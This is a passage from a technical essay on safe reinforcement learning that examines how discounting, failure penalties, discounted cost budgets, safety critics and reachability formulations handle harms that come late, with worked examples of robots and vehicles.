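In this task the agent passes the cliff before it reaches the goal. A fall ten steps before the goal counts 11 times as much as the goal at γ = 0.99, and about 10,000 times as much at γ = 0.5. The canal robot instead collects its extra parcel first and loses deliveries afterwards. Lowering γ is therefore a safety measure only if every serious danger comes before the reward that draws the agent towards it. One robot can easily face both kinds of danger. A lower γ might keep it off an icy bridge on the way to a customer but also lead it to crack its axle.

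### States from which failure is certain

Harm often becomes unavoidable well before it happens. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, illustrate this with a car approaching a pedestrian. The car can brake in time if it is far enough away, but once it is too close, it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a failure but every sequence of actions from it leads to one.

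The van from the previous section, travelling at 15 metres per second, needs 22.5 metres to stop, so at 20 metres from a pedestrian it is in an irrecoverable state. Even under full braking, it reaches the pedestrian two seconds later, still moving at 5 metres per second. If the controller makes ten decisions a second, the collision comes 20 steps later, and no action in those steps can prevent it. The penalty has to deter the earlier decision that took the van too close, so it must still be large enough after discounting over the whole delay.

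Let H be the longest possible delay, in steps, between entering an irrecoverable state and failing, whatever the agent does. The van can stop within three seconds, so its H is at most 30 steps. An engineer using this approach must list the failures and have a rough idea of H, but does not need to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing the dynamics.

### Deriving the size of the penalty

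Thomas and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics and a finite H. In their model, a failed agent stays in the failed state forever and receives −C on every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. They compare the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one.

1. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best earn r_max for H steps and then −C for ever. This is worth [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1−γ).
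2. After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure for ever. At worst it earns r_min on every step, which is worth r_min/(1−γ).
3. The safe action is certain to be better if the first amount is below the second. Multiplying both by 1−γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With a C of this size, the optimal policy never takes an unsafe action when a safe one exists. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound gives:

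| H | C per step, γ = 0.99 | Equivalent single penalty | C per step, γ = 0.999 | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 0.010 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 | 0.11 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million | 1.7 | 1,720 |

The agent loses C on every step after the failure, so the equivalent one-time penalty at the moment of failure is C/(1−γ). The two are easy to confuse. If γ = 0.99 and a programmer ends the episode at a failure and subtracts 0.11 once, the penalty is a hundred times too small. For H = 10, the agent could then earn 9.6 before failing and lose only 0.1 for the failure.

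The level of the rewards matters as well as their range. If they run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the required C for H = 10 rises from 0.11 to 1.11. An agent that expects no positive rewards has none to lose by failing, so the penalty alone has to deter failure.

For the van, with rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.35. If engineers raise the van's decision rate to 100 a second but leave γ unchanged, H becomes 300 and the required C rises to 19.

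The bound can be far larger than a particular problem needs. For example, the shortcut might earn one extra parcel and break the robot's axle 500 rounds later. Rewards before the break are 1 or 2 parcels, so at γ = 0.99 the bound requires C to exceed 150, but any C above 0.52 is enough. The bound is so much larger because it covers the case where a robot earns the extra parcel on every round until the break, while this robot earns it only once. A designer who can solve the model should therefore calculate the required penalty directly, and use the bound only when that is impossible.

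### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a more general result for a penalty p that the agent pays once, on failing. Let T be the longest time that any doomed state can last before failure, and let τ be the agent's time constant, so that γ = e^(−1/τ) per step. In continuous time, the best that can happen in a doomed state is to earn at the highest available rate R until time T and then pay p. This has to be worth less than V_min, the lowest value that the best safe policy has in any state from which failure is avoidable. The condition is

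p > (Rτ − V_min)·e^(T/τ) − Rτ.

Above this threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible. It also performs as well as any safe policy can, so the penalty does not reduce performance. It remains optimal if p is raised further, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty.

The required penalty grows exponentially with T/τ, the time to failure divided by the agent's time constant. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time, but if it falls, it gains 1 per unit of time until it hits the ground and breaks. It can end the losses safely by reaching the far end of the shelf, which takes up to five units of time. With τ = 1, their formula gives a required penalty of 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, 295 if it lasts five, and about 44,000 if it lasts ten.

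More patience does not always reduce the penalty needed. For a fall of one unit, the required penalty drops from 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.3 at τ = 2, but then rises to 5.4 at τ = 10. A more patient robot gives more weight to the unpleasant journey along the shelf, which makes jumping off more attractive.

The reward function can also make a large penalty necessary. In a simplified satellite problem with γ = 0.6, the satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If it earns a reward only for resting at the right height, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns a reward for being near that height at any speed, the required penalty is 111, because the satellite can still collect rewards after failure has become unavoidable. If the reward function instead punishes high speed, the required penalty is 136, because some safe states become unattractive.

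The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and a limit on the time to failure. The second assumption can fail in smooth models. For example, a motorised pendulum that has only just passed the point of no return can take arbitrarily long to fall. Massiani and colleagues also leave open whether the result holds when a neural network represents the values or the policy. The theorem applies only to a complete ban on failure, since a penalty alone cannot reliably hold an agent to a permitted non-zero risk of failure.

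The SAC algorithm rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty makes the resulting policy completely safe, because every action keeps some probability of being chosen. A large enough finite penalty does make the most likely action in each state safe, so an engineer can train the agent with randomness and then deploy it to take only the most likely action. The more the algorithm rewards randomness, the larger this penalty has to be.

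### Environments with random outcomes

When outcomes are random, even the safest action may carry some risk, so a larger penalty may lower the value of safe actions too. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension of their bound to this case but did not test it. An acceptable action leads to failure with a probability below p, and any other action leads to failure within H steps with a probability of at least q. A large penalty can separate the two only if qγᴴ is greater than p. But they also remark that q cannot exceed p, in which case no penalty is large enough. The extension seems useful only when there is a clear gap between the risks of acceptable actions and all others.

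Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, approach the problem without discounting. They consider tasks in which the agent must eventually reach an end state, and some end states are unsafe. Their "Minmax penalty" depends on two properties of the environment:

- The diameter D is the longest expected time to reach an end state, from any starting point and under any policy that is sure to reach one.
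- The controllability, written κ here, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For each pair of policies, take the largest difference in that chance across all states; κ is the smallest such figure over all pairs.

A penalty larger than (r_max − r_min)D/κ, and larger than the worst ordinary reward, makes every optimal policy minimise the probability of failure.

Suppose a robot loses 1 for each step of a trip except the last. The pavement takes 20 steps and is safe. The towpath takes 10 and ends in the canal 2% of the time. Then D = 20 and κ = 0.02, so the formula gives a penalty of 1,000. With a penalty of P for ending in the canal, the pavement scores −19 and the towpath −9 − 0.02P, so any penalty above 500 keeps the robot on the pavement. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' statement that any penalty smaller than the formula's gives an unsafe policy is therefore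 too strong.

Without discounting, the required penalty grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Rare accidents are the harder problem. If the towpath sank one robot in a million, the formula would give a penalty of 20 million, because the aim is to minimise the chance of failure however long the detour. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) describes this trade-off for deterministic tasks, where the penalty, measured in step costs, is the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid a bad region. A designer can more easily judge whether a 50-step detour is reasonable than whether a penalty of 50 is.

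Calculating D and κ exactly requires knowing the full dynamics, so the ROSARL agent estimates its penalty while it learns. It records the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty for failing. In a grid with a lava cell, it learned larger penalties when its moves were more likely to go wrong. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation where a robot seeks a goal among hazards and any collision ends the episode. Over ten runs, the ROSARL agent failed far less often than an ordinary learning algorithm and two algorithms with a cost limit of zero. It also received less reward, partly because moving directly towards the goal increased the reward.

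### Tests on simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues built their bound into an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). It learns several models of the environment, uses them to simulate short sequences of steps, and recalculates C from the rewards observed so far. They tested it on four simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward: a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. An episode ended when the cheetah's head touched the ground or any of the others fell over. All experiments used γ = 0.99 and H = 10, with five runs per method.

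SMBPO matched or beat the returns of four model-free methods, with "a fraction of the violations". Thomas and colleagues plotted the violation counts but did not tabulate them. Without the penalty, the same algorithm learned about as quickly but failed more often. When they fixed the penalty C by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations but slowed learning.

Two details weaken the comparison. The rival methods estimated risk with a separate discount factor, tuned to 0.5 or 0.6, so their estimates covered only the next two or three steps. And SMBPO's safety guarantee requires the agent to use the worst-case prediction from its models, but the tested version averaged the predictions because the worst case seemed too conservative.

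Zhang and Guo ran SMBPO again in two later studies, with three runs of a million steps on each robot. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022), it earned high returns with few violations on all four. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025), it failed to learn a good policy for the ant. The later study also divided the average reward per step by the number of violations and multiplied the result by 1,000:

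| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMBPO | 28.68 | 147.00 | 5.74 | 0.69 |
| Recovery RL | 13.12 | 146.30 | 7.10 | 0.71 |
| Zhang and Guo's method | 23.54 | 173.72 | 8.86 | 0.72 |

The other two methods in the table were given demonstration data beforehand. SMBPO has the best ratio on the ant, the only robot it failed to train properly. A robot that barely moves will rarely fall, so designers should look at rewards and violations separately.

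These experiments support using penalties for failures that follow within about ten steps, where the bound requires a C of only about a tenth of the reward range. They don't test a harm that comes 1,000 steps later. Neither does an experiment in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which found that changing γ to 0.98 or 0.995 had no significant effect on failures when balancing a pole on a cart. A pole that can no longer be saved falls quickly, so all these horizons are long enough to include the fall.

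That method does have a useful feature. Its safety component earns 1 for every safe step and pays 1/(1−γ) once on failing. If Q is its value under the current policy, the expected time to failure is at least

ln[(1 − (1−γ)Q)/2] / ln γ.

At γ = 0.99, a Q of 50 means an average of at least 138 steps before failure, and a Q of 99 means at least 527. An engineer can compare these figures with how long the machine has to run, provided the learned Q is accurate.

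### Why very large penalties hamper learning

An enormous penalty makes learning worse in practice, for several reasons, although in theory it would spare the designer from working out an exact size. One example is the single penalty of 2.3 million in the table above, for H = 1,000 and γ = 0.99.

If one episode in 10,000 ends in failure, the penalty averages 230 per episode with a standard deviation of 23,000. Estimating that average to within about 1 would take roughly 500 million episodes. With fewer episodes, the estimate depends mostly on how many failures happen to be in the data.

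A neural network also has to represent values from −2.3 million to 100. A 0.1% error near a failure is 2,300, while the values of a good action and a mediocre one may differ by only 1. Training usually minimises squared error, so errors near failures dominate the loss and the network doesn't learn the small differences that matter for the task. The large penalty also hinders exploration, because an agent that has failed once may avoid everything nearby, including the safe route to its goal.

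A penalty sized for late harm is too large for early harm. The 2.3 million is meant to be worth about 100 after 1,000 steps of discounting. If a failure would happen immediately, the agent faces the full amount, and it will give up a parcel to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of failure. If the designer has underestimated the delay and it is really 1,100 steps, the penalty needs to be 2.7 times as large.

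Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, and mention methods that adjust it step by step during training. Raising γ helps much more than adjusting the penalty, provided the learning algorithm still works at the higher value. In the table, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the single penalty for H = 1,000 from 2.3 million to 1,720.

Applying the penalty earlier also keeps it small. At γ = 0.99, deterring the robot from cracking its axle takes a penalty of 52 parcels if it is applied when the axle breaks, but only 0.34 of a parcel if it is applied when the axle cracks. The lost deliveries provide the rest of the deterrent. Applying the penalty at the earlier point requires a sensor or an inspection that can detect the crack.

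Where no such sensor exists, the agent can learn to predict failure and be penalised for the predicted risk. Zhang and Guo's 2022 method penalises each step by a constant λ times the predicted probability of failure. They assume that this probability rises steadily as a failure approaches, and derive a lower bound on λ. For a failure 1,000 steps away, with γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, the bound is about 306 if the agent treats a predicted risk above 50% as unsafe. With the 90% threshold used in their experiments, it is about 15,000. The method therefore gets most of its benefit from recognising danger early, when the prediction is least certain.

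Even a well-sized penalty leaves the agent with one score that combines performance and harm. *COP-Q* (2026) compared a learner that uses such a score with one that estimates safety separately, on four simulated walking robots. Over 1,000 test episodes, the learner with the combined score fell more often, especially with the humanoid and the hopper, even though it had used cautious estimates of that score throughout training.

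## Limiting harm with a discounted budget

Instead of putting a price on harm, a designer can treat it as a separate cost and limit the total. In a constrained MDP, each step brings a reward r and a cost c, and the planner looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

The cost could be 1 for every step on which a van breaks the speed limit, or 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The budget d is the maximum discounted cost the policy may incur on average. The designer now has to decide how much harm is acceptable instead of how many parcels a crash is worth. But harm is discounted in the same way as reward, so late harm barely counts against the budget.

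*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, describes a discounted limit on harm as one of the most popular ways to write a safety requirement. It lists 18 algorithms that learn under such a limit by interacting with their environment. Only one of them is guaranteed to keep the agent within the limit during training.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

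If the designer knows the model, the linear program for the canal robot needs only one more line. Let sinking cost 1, so that a towpath round costs 0.02 on average, and set d = 0.05. At γ = 0.9, the program is to maximise

x₁ + 2x₂ subject to 0.1x₁ + 0.118x₂ = 1 and 0.02x₂ ≤ 0.05,

where x₁ and x₂ again count discounted pavement and towpath rounds. Always taking the towpath gives x₂ = 8.47 and a cost of 0.17, which is over budget. The limit caps x₂ at 2.5, which leaves x₁ = 7.05 and a score of 12.05. To achieve this, the robot takes the towpath at random in 2.5/9.55, or 26%, of rounds. Neither fixed choice does as well, because always taking the towpath breaks the limit and always taking the pavement scores only 10. With one cost limit, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

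With a budget, the Bellman equation no longer identifies the best policy, because what the planner may do in one state depends on how much of the budget it uses in the others. As a result, the learning guarantees in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) require data in proportion to the square of the number of states, whereas an ordinary MDP needs data only in proportion to the number of states. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of budget limits.

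Most learning algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier λ instead of a linear program. The agent maximises the return from r − λc, where λ is the penalty per unit of cost. When reward and cost share one discount factor, this is an ordinary discounted return. The algorithm raises λ while the policy is over budget and lowers it while the policy is under budget.

For the canal robot, the right penalty is λ = 41. Both routes then score 10, and adding back 41 × 0.05 for the budget gives the best achievable score of 12.05. However, the penalty alone does not determine what the robot should do. Just below 41 it always takes the towpath, just above 41 it always takes the pavement, and at exactly 41 every mixture of the two scores the same.

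Massiani and colleagues give a starker example with γ = 0.1 and a permitted discounted risk of 0.01. An agent chooses once between a safe action, which earns nothing, and a risky one. The risky action leads to failure at the next step, where the agent earns 1. One step later, the agent receives a penalty p. If it takes the risky action with probability θ, its discounted risk is 0.1θ, so the best permitted θ is 0.1. The penalised score is 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p). At p = 10 this is zero for every θ, so an agent that always fails gets the same score as one that never fails.

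The critical penalty is 10 for any permitted risk above zero, so the designer's chosen limit cannot be inferred from it. Duality theory guarantees only that the best permitted policy is among those with the highest penalised score, not that a learning algorithm will pick it. This difficulty disappears if the permitted risk is zero, because a deterministic policy is then enough and the penalty thresholds from the previous section apply.

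Repeatedly adjusting λ also tends to be numerically unstable, as Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They add that the policy becomes safe only as training converges, so the policies the agent follows during training have little or no guarantee of safety.

### Violations that begin late

Suppose every violation costs 1, with γ = 0.99 and d = 1. A single violation at step 0 uses up the whole budget. Violating at every step from step k onwards costs

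γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + γᵏ⁺² + … = γᵏ/(1−γ) = 100 × 0.99ᵏ,

which is below 1 from k = 459. An agent can therefore behave perfectly until step 459, violate the rule at every step after that for ever, and still be within its budget.

| Violations start at step | Consecutive violations within budget |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 200 | 7 |
| 300 | 22 |
| 400 | 81 |
| 459 | no limit |

The unspent part of a discounted budget grows over time. If the agent has b left and incurs a cost of c now, it has (b − c)/γ left as measured from the next step. At γ = 0.99, the unspent part grows by about 1% per step, so a budget of 1 grows to 100.8 after 459 steps without any cost. That is enough to allow a violation at every step from then on, because if each violation has a cost of 1, their total discounted cost is 100.

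An agent that uses the same γ for reward and cost has no particular reason to save up violations in this way or to avoid doing so, because the reward from a late violation shrinks as much as its cost. If each violation earns an extra 1, a single immediate violation adds 1 to the return and endless violations from step 459 add 0.99, so the planner treats the two as almost equivalent. Which one occurs depends on when the opportunities arise. The limit is therefore weakest for machines whose opportunities for violations come late, such as a robot that can skip more and more maintenance as its parts wear.

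### A single failure at an unknown time

Many safety requirements concern one event, such as a crash, rather than a series of violations. Let τ be the step at which the failure happens. If it costs 1 and can happen only once, its discounted cost is γ^τ, or zero if it never happens, and the limit becomes

E[γ^τ] ≤ d.

A budget of d = 0.01 can allow a chance of failure higher than 1%. In the example from Massiani and colleagues, it allowed the agent to fail with a probability of 10%, because the failure came one step later and γ was 0.1.

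The limit does imply a bound on the probability of failure by a given step T. If the failure comes at or before T, then γ^τ is at least γᵀ. Hence γᵀ × P(τ ≤ T) ≤ E[γ^τ] ≤ d, and so

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ d/γᵀ.

| Step T | Highest possible probability of failure by T (γ = 0.99, d = 0.01) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 7.5% |
| 300 | 20% |
| 400 | 56% |
| 458 | 99.8% |
| 459 or later | 100% |

After step 458, the limit guarantees nothing. The bound cannot be tightened, because a policy that fails at step T with probability d/γᵀ, and otherwise never fails, meets the limit exactly. The robot whose axle is certain to break after 500 rounds has a discounted risk of 0.0066, so it passes a limit of 0.01.

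Steady risks also add up to more than d over time. If a machine has the same chance of failing at every step, a limit of d = 0.01 at γ = 0.99 allows a failure chance of about one in 9,900 per step, which amounts to a 64% chance of failure over 10,000 steps. The canal robot that takes the towpath in 26% of rounds has a discounted risk of 0.05, but half of such robots sink within about 132 rounds, and all of them sink eventually.

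A designer who wants the probability of failure by step T to be at most ε can set d = εγᵀ. For a limit of 1% by step 1,000, this gives d = 0.00000043 at γ = 0.99 and d = 0.009 at γ = 0.9999. The first value is a poor choice because it also forbids any immediate risk of failure above one in 2.3 million, which may leave the agent with no useful actions.

A limit of exactly zero avoids the problem in principle, because γ^τ is positive for every finite τ. In practice, a learned estimate is not accurate enough to distinguish 0 from 0.00004, which is the discounted risk of a guaranteed failure 1,000 steps away when γ = 0.99.

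### Safety critics

The same quantity appears in many learning systems as a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the risk of failure from the current state and action. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses a standard version with its own discount factor, γ_safe. The critic's value is 1 in a failed state and otherwise γ_safe times its expected value at the next step. It therefore estimates E[γ_safe^τ], although people often describe its output as a probability of failure.

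Honari and colleagues give a lower bound on this reading when failure is already certain. If every irrecoverable state leads to failure within H steps, then t steps after entering one, the reading is at least γ_safe^(H−t). Just after entry, the bound is only γ_safe^H.

The van that is 20 metres from a pedestrian will hit them 20 steps later even if it brakes at once. With γ_safe = 0.6, one of the values used by the rival methods in the SMBPO experiments, an accurate critic outputs 0.00004 at this distance. A controller that intervenes when the output reaches 0.1 does so four steps, or 0.4 seconds, before the collision. With γ_safe = 0.99, the output at 20 metres is 0.82. In general, the output for an inevitable failure reaches an alarm threshold ε only when the failure is at most ln ε/ln γ_safe steps away.

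Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, start from the quantity a designer wants, the probability that the agent never fails. This probability satisfies a Bellman-type equation, but the update is generally not a contraction, so they introduce a safety discount factor γ_h. Their discounted safety value is the probability that the agent doesn't fail before the process ends, when the process has probability 1−γ_h of ending after each step. This value equals 1 − E[γ_h^τ], where τ is the time of the first failure. For any fixed policy, it approaches the undiscounted probability as γ_h approaches 1.

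The agent checks this value at every step and switches to a backup policy if it falls below 1 − δ. Repeating the check lets the agent detect a distant failure as it gets closer, but this helps only if the agent can still avoid the failure by then. With γ_h = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the decision that cracks the axle passes the check, and the check doesn't fail until 42 rounds later, when the axle is already cracked.

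The experiments used a simulated running robot with a speed limit, and the agent had to adapt to new tasks. Over three training runs, the method kept the number of unsafe steps near zero. A competing method that limited expected cost reduced violations, but not to near zero. Because speeding is an immediate violation, the experiments provide little evidence about failures that come hundreds of steps after their cause.

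### Changing the weight on late costs

One fix is to discount costs with a separate factor γ_c that is closer to 1. Two others are to leave costs undiscounted or to limit the long-run average cost. The table shows the result of each fix for two patterns of late violations.

| Limit | Every step from 459 on | Steps 459 to 1,458 only |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted at 0.99, at most 1 | 0.99, allowed | 0.99, allowed |
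| Discounted at 0.9999, at most 1 | 9,551, forbidden | 909, forbidden |
| Undiscounted total, at most 1 | infinite, forbidden | 1,000, forbidden |
| Average per step, at most 0.01 | 1, forbidden | 0, allowed |

A higher γ_c delays the loophole but does not remove it. With γ_c = 0.9999 and a budget of 1, the agent can violate the rule at every step from step 92,099 onward. If the machine will be out of service by then, that delay may be enough.

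Separate factors also make the problem harder to solve. The reward and the weighted penalty for harm no longer combine into a single discounted return, so the algorithm has to estimate them separately. The weight of harm relative to reward also changes over time, in proportion to (γ_c/γ)ᵗ. With γ = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.9999, a violation at step 500 counts about 145 times as much relative to reward as one at step 0. The best policy therefore becomes more cautious over time, so it must depend on the time step as well as the current state. If γ_c is lower than γ, as when a safety critic uses a shorter horizon than the reward, the relative weight of harm falls over time and the agent gains by postponing violations.

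An undiscounted total counts every violation equally, whenever it happens. It also bounds the chance of failure, because the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 therefore keeps that probability at or below 1% for the whole episode. This bound can be very conservative. If a robot that enters a danger zone always stays there for 50 steps, the same limit allows it to enter with a probability of at most 0.02%.

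This approach needs tasks that end. Chow and colleagues assume that every episode finishes within a fixed number of steps, and note that discounting future costs is an alternative when it does not. Their method begins with a policy that already meets the limit. It then assigns each state a number L that is high enough to cover the remaining cost, with L at the start no greater than the budget. In each state the agent may choose only actions for which

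expected cost now + expected L at the next state ≤ L at this state.

A policy that meets this condition everywhere also meets the limit on the total. The agent can therefore check its compliance one step at a time, including during training. The limit applies only within an episode, so a designer who splits a long task into short episodes gives the agent a new budget each time.

An average-cost limit suits endless tasks and catches violations that never stop, but like average reward, it gives no weight to anything that happens only finitely often. Adding a discounted limit does not fully solve this, because a policy whose violations start at step 459 and stop after a million steps meets both limits.

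### Limits that hold in every run

All the limits so far apply to averages, so some runs may go far over budget if others stay well under it. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the stricter requirement that the total cost so far must stay within the budget B at every step of every possible run. They compare it with a car's fuel, since a car that runs out of fuel stops even if it would have had enough on average.

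For example, a robot might be allowed at most one hard bump in two rounds. The first round has an unavoidable 50% chance of a bump. In the second round, a shortcut earns ten extra parcels but always causes a bump. If the limit applies only to the expected number of bumps, the robot can take the shortcut at random half the time, which gives it a 25% chance of two bumps. A robot that remembers the first round can take the shortcut only if it has not yet had a bump. It earns the same on average and never exceeds the limit. A robot that doesn't remember must always avoid the shortcut to be sure of staying within the limit.

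McMahan and Zhu prove that this kind of memory is sufficient in general. The best policy can be deterministic if it depends on both the state and the cost so far. The designer adds the cost so far to the state, removes every action that could immediately exceed the budget, and solves the result as an ordinary MDP. Policies designed to limit only the expected cost can break the stricter limit by any amount, and lowering their budget until they comply can make them arbitrarily bad at the task.

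Choosing the best actions under a fixed total can take a lot of computing time. The problem is at least as hard as the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a limited weight, so solving it exactly is NP-hard. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that complies is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the number of different totals the agent might have spent, which can double with each step. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, with one state and two actions, the exact method took around a minute for 15 steps.

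Rounding each cost down to a multiple of a small unit reduces the number of possible totals. If the unit is εB/H for a task of H steps, the rounding errors add up to at most εB, so the policy exceeds its budget B by at most that amount. With ε = 0.1, this method solved problems of 100 steps in about two seconds. Planning with a budget of B/(1+ε) prevents the overspending but may reduce reward. McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* extends such approximations to a broad class of limits, including limits on expected cost and on the probability of going over budget.

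A limit on every run must also hold when luck is bad. In the example, no policy complies if the budget is lowered from 1 bump to 0.99, because the first round alone might exceed it. Such a limit also cannot be set to accept only a small risk. If sinking counts as 1 unit of harm, a budget below 1 rules out the towpath entirely, and a budget of 1 permits every route.

Tracking the spent budget does not help with late harm if the budget is still discounted. Wachi and colleagues list two algorithms, Sauté RL and Simmer RL, for problems in which the discounted cost must stay within budget with probability 1. The savings-account arithmetic applies to every run in these problems. With γ_c = 0.99 and a budget of 1, an agent can stay within budget and still violate the rule at every step from step 459 onward.

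### Making violations shorten the horizon

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the budget with an imaginary chance that the agent's rewards end. After a step with cost c, the rewards continue with probability α = e^(−λc), where λ here sets the severity. The method multiplies the current reward by α and uses γα as the discount factor for that step. With λ = 0.2, a violation of size 1 removes 18% of the current reward and of all later rewards, and ten such violations together remove 86%.

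The matching safety requirement is a minimum probability that the agent survives until a random end, which has a 1−γ chance of occurring at each step. A multiplier for this requirement adds a constant to the reward on every step the agent survives. Many warning signals can feed into the same α, so the designer needs only one multiplier. Milosevic and colleagues argue that this approach is better suited to signals that a machine is operating badly, such as excessive force on a joint, than to resources it can use up, such as fuel.

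Late violations still reduce the survival probability very little, because the random end depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, an agent that violates the rule at every step from 459 onwards has a survival probability of at least 99%, whatever the value of λ.

Survival probability is also different from expected total cost. Suppose 1% of runs go badly wrong. Once survival in those runs is close to zero, making them ten times worse hardly changes the overall survival probability, but it multiplies their contribution to expected cost by ten. Milosevic and colleagues prove that expected cost can be arbitrarily large for the same survival probability. The survival and expected-cost requirements match exactly only when the accumulated cost at the random end follows an exponential distribution. The method also discourages bad actions without forbidding them, and Milosevic and colleagues recommend other tools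 where a designer needs certified safety.

### Training on one cost and scoring another

Whether a benchmark reveals these problems depends on whether it discounts costs when adding them up. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, scores the undiscounted cost of an episode, usually against a limit of 25. Its navigation episodes last 1,000 steps, so the limit allows an average cost of 0.025 per step. If an engineer instead uses 25 as the budget for a discounted cost with γ = 0.99, an agent can incur a steady cost of 0.25 per step and stay within the budget. Its undiscounted total for the episode is then 250, ten times the benchmark's limit.

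Correctly converting the limit to a discounted budget of 2.5 fixes the problem when costs are steady, but not when they come late. An agent that is safe for 500 steps and then incurs a cost of 1 on each of the remaining 500 has a discounted cost of 0.65, which is within the budget, but a benchmark score of 500.

Milosevic and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when testing their method on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. They converted the limit of 25 into a per-step threshold of 25(1−γ) but measured the results with the benchmark's own cost. On PointGoal, where a robot drives to targets among hazards, neither of their two algorithms met the limit after a million training steps. One did after three million, with an average cost of 23.3, but the standard deviation was 11.4, so the average is weak evidence that any particular trained agent complies. On CarButton, where a simulated car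 has to press the right buttons, versions with a fixed severity either exceeded the limit or lost most of their reward.

The undiscounted total fully counts violations that an agent delays until late in the episode, but only up to step 1,000. A designer whose machine will run for longer needs longer test episodes, and should plot the cost against the step number as well as adding it up. If the cost is still rising when the episode ends, the total is a poor guide to later costs.

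## Limiting harm at the worst moment of a trajectory

A budget limits the total over a trajectory, but many safety rules must hold at every moment. For example, a van should never come within two metres of a pedestrian, however well it drove beforehand. A designer can express such a rule by scoring each trajectory by its worst moment.

The designer starts with a safety reading ℓ(s), a number that shows how close state s is to breaking the rule. A positive reading means that the state is unsafe. The safety value of a state is the worst reading that will ever occur from there:

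V(s₀) = max{ℓ(s₀), ℓ(s₁), ℓ(s₂), …}.

For the van, let the reading be 2 minus the distance to the pedestrian in metres. The van needs 22.5 metres to stop. If it starts braking 30 metres away, it stops 7.5 metres short, so its safety value is −5.5. If it starts 20 metres away, it will hit the pedestrian, so its safety value is +2, even though the reading when it starts braking is −18. The safety value therefore shows that the state is irrecoverable before the current reading does. Its size also shows how much room the van has to spare.

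Because only the worst moment counts, a thousand unsafe steps score the same as one equally severe step. This measure suits collisions better than noise or pollution, whose harm depends on how long they last.

### Why the undiscounted equation is hard to learn

If outcomes are certain and the policy is fixed, the worst future reading is either the present one or the worst from the next state on. This gives the safety Bellman equation:

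V(s) = max{ℓ(s), V(s′)}.

For the best possible policy, V(s′) becomes the lowest value that any action can lead to.

Engineers have long solved equations of this kind on a grid of states, in a field known as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that practical uses of the grid method have been limited to about six dimensions, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has a trillion points. For larger systems, researchers try to learn the safety value from experience.

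Learning is difficult because the update is not a contraction, so it isn't guaranteed to bring two guesses closer together. The update takes the maximum of the current reading and the guess for the next state. If two guesses differ by d at every state and both are higher than every reading, the maximum is always the next state's guess, and the results still differ by d.

The equation can also have many solutions. A parked robot with a reading of −1 stays in the same state forever, so its equation is V = max{−1, V}, and every number from −1 upwards solves it. A learner that starts with a guess of 5 keeps 5 and treats a safe robot as bound to fail. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) points out that repeated updates therefore need a specific starting guess to reach the right answer. Starting from V = ℓ works, since after k updates each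 estimate is the worst reading over the next k steps. But a neural network starts from arbitrary guesses and makes new errors during training, and this update may never correct an estimate that is too high.

### How discounting moves the boundary

In 2019 Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1−γ)ℓ(s) + γ max{ℓ(s), V(s′)}.

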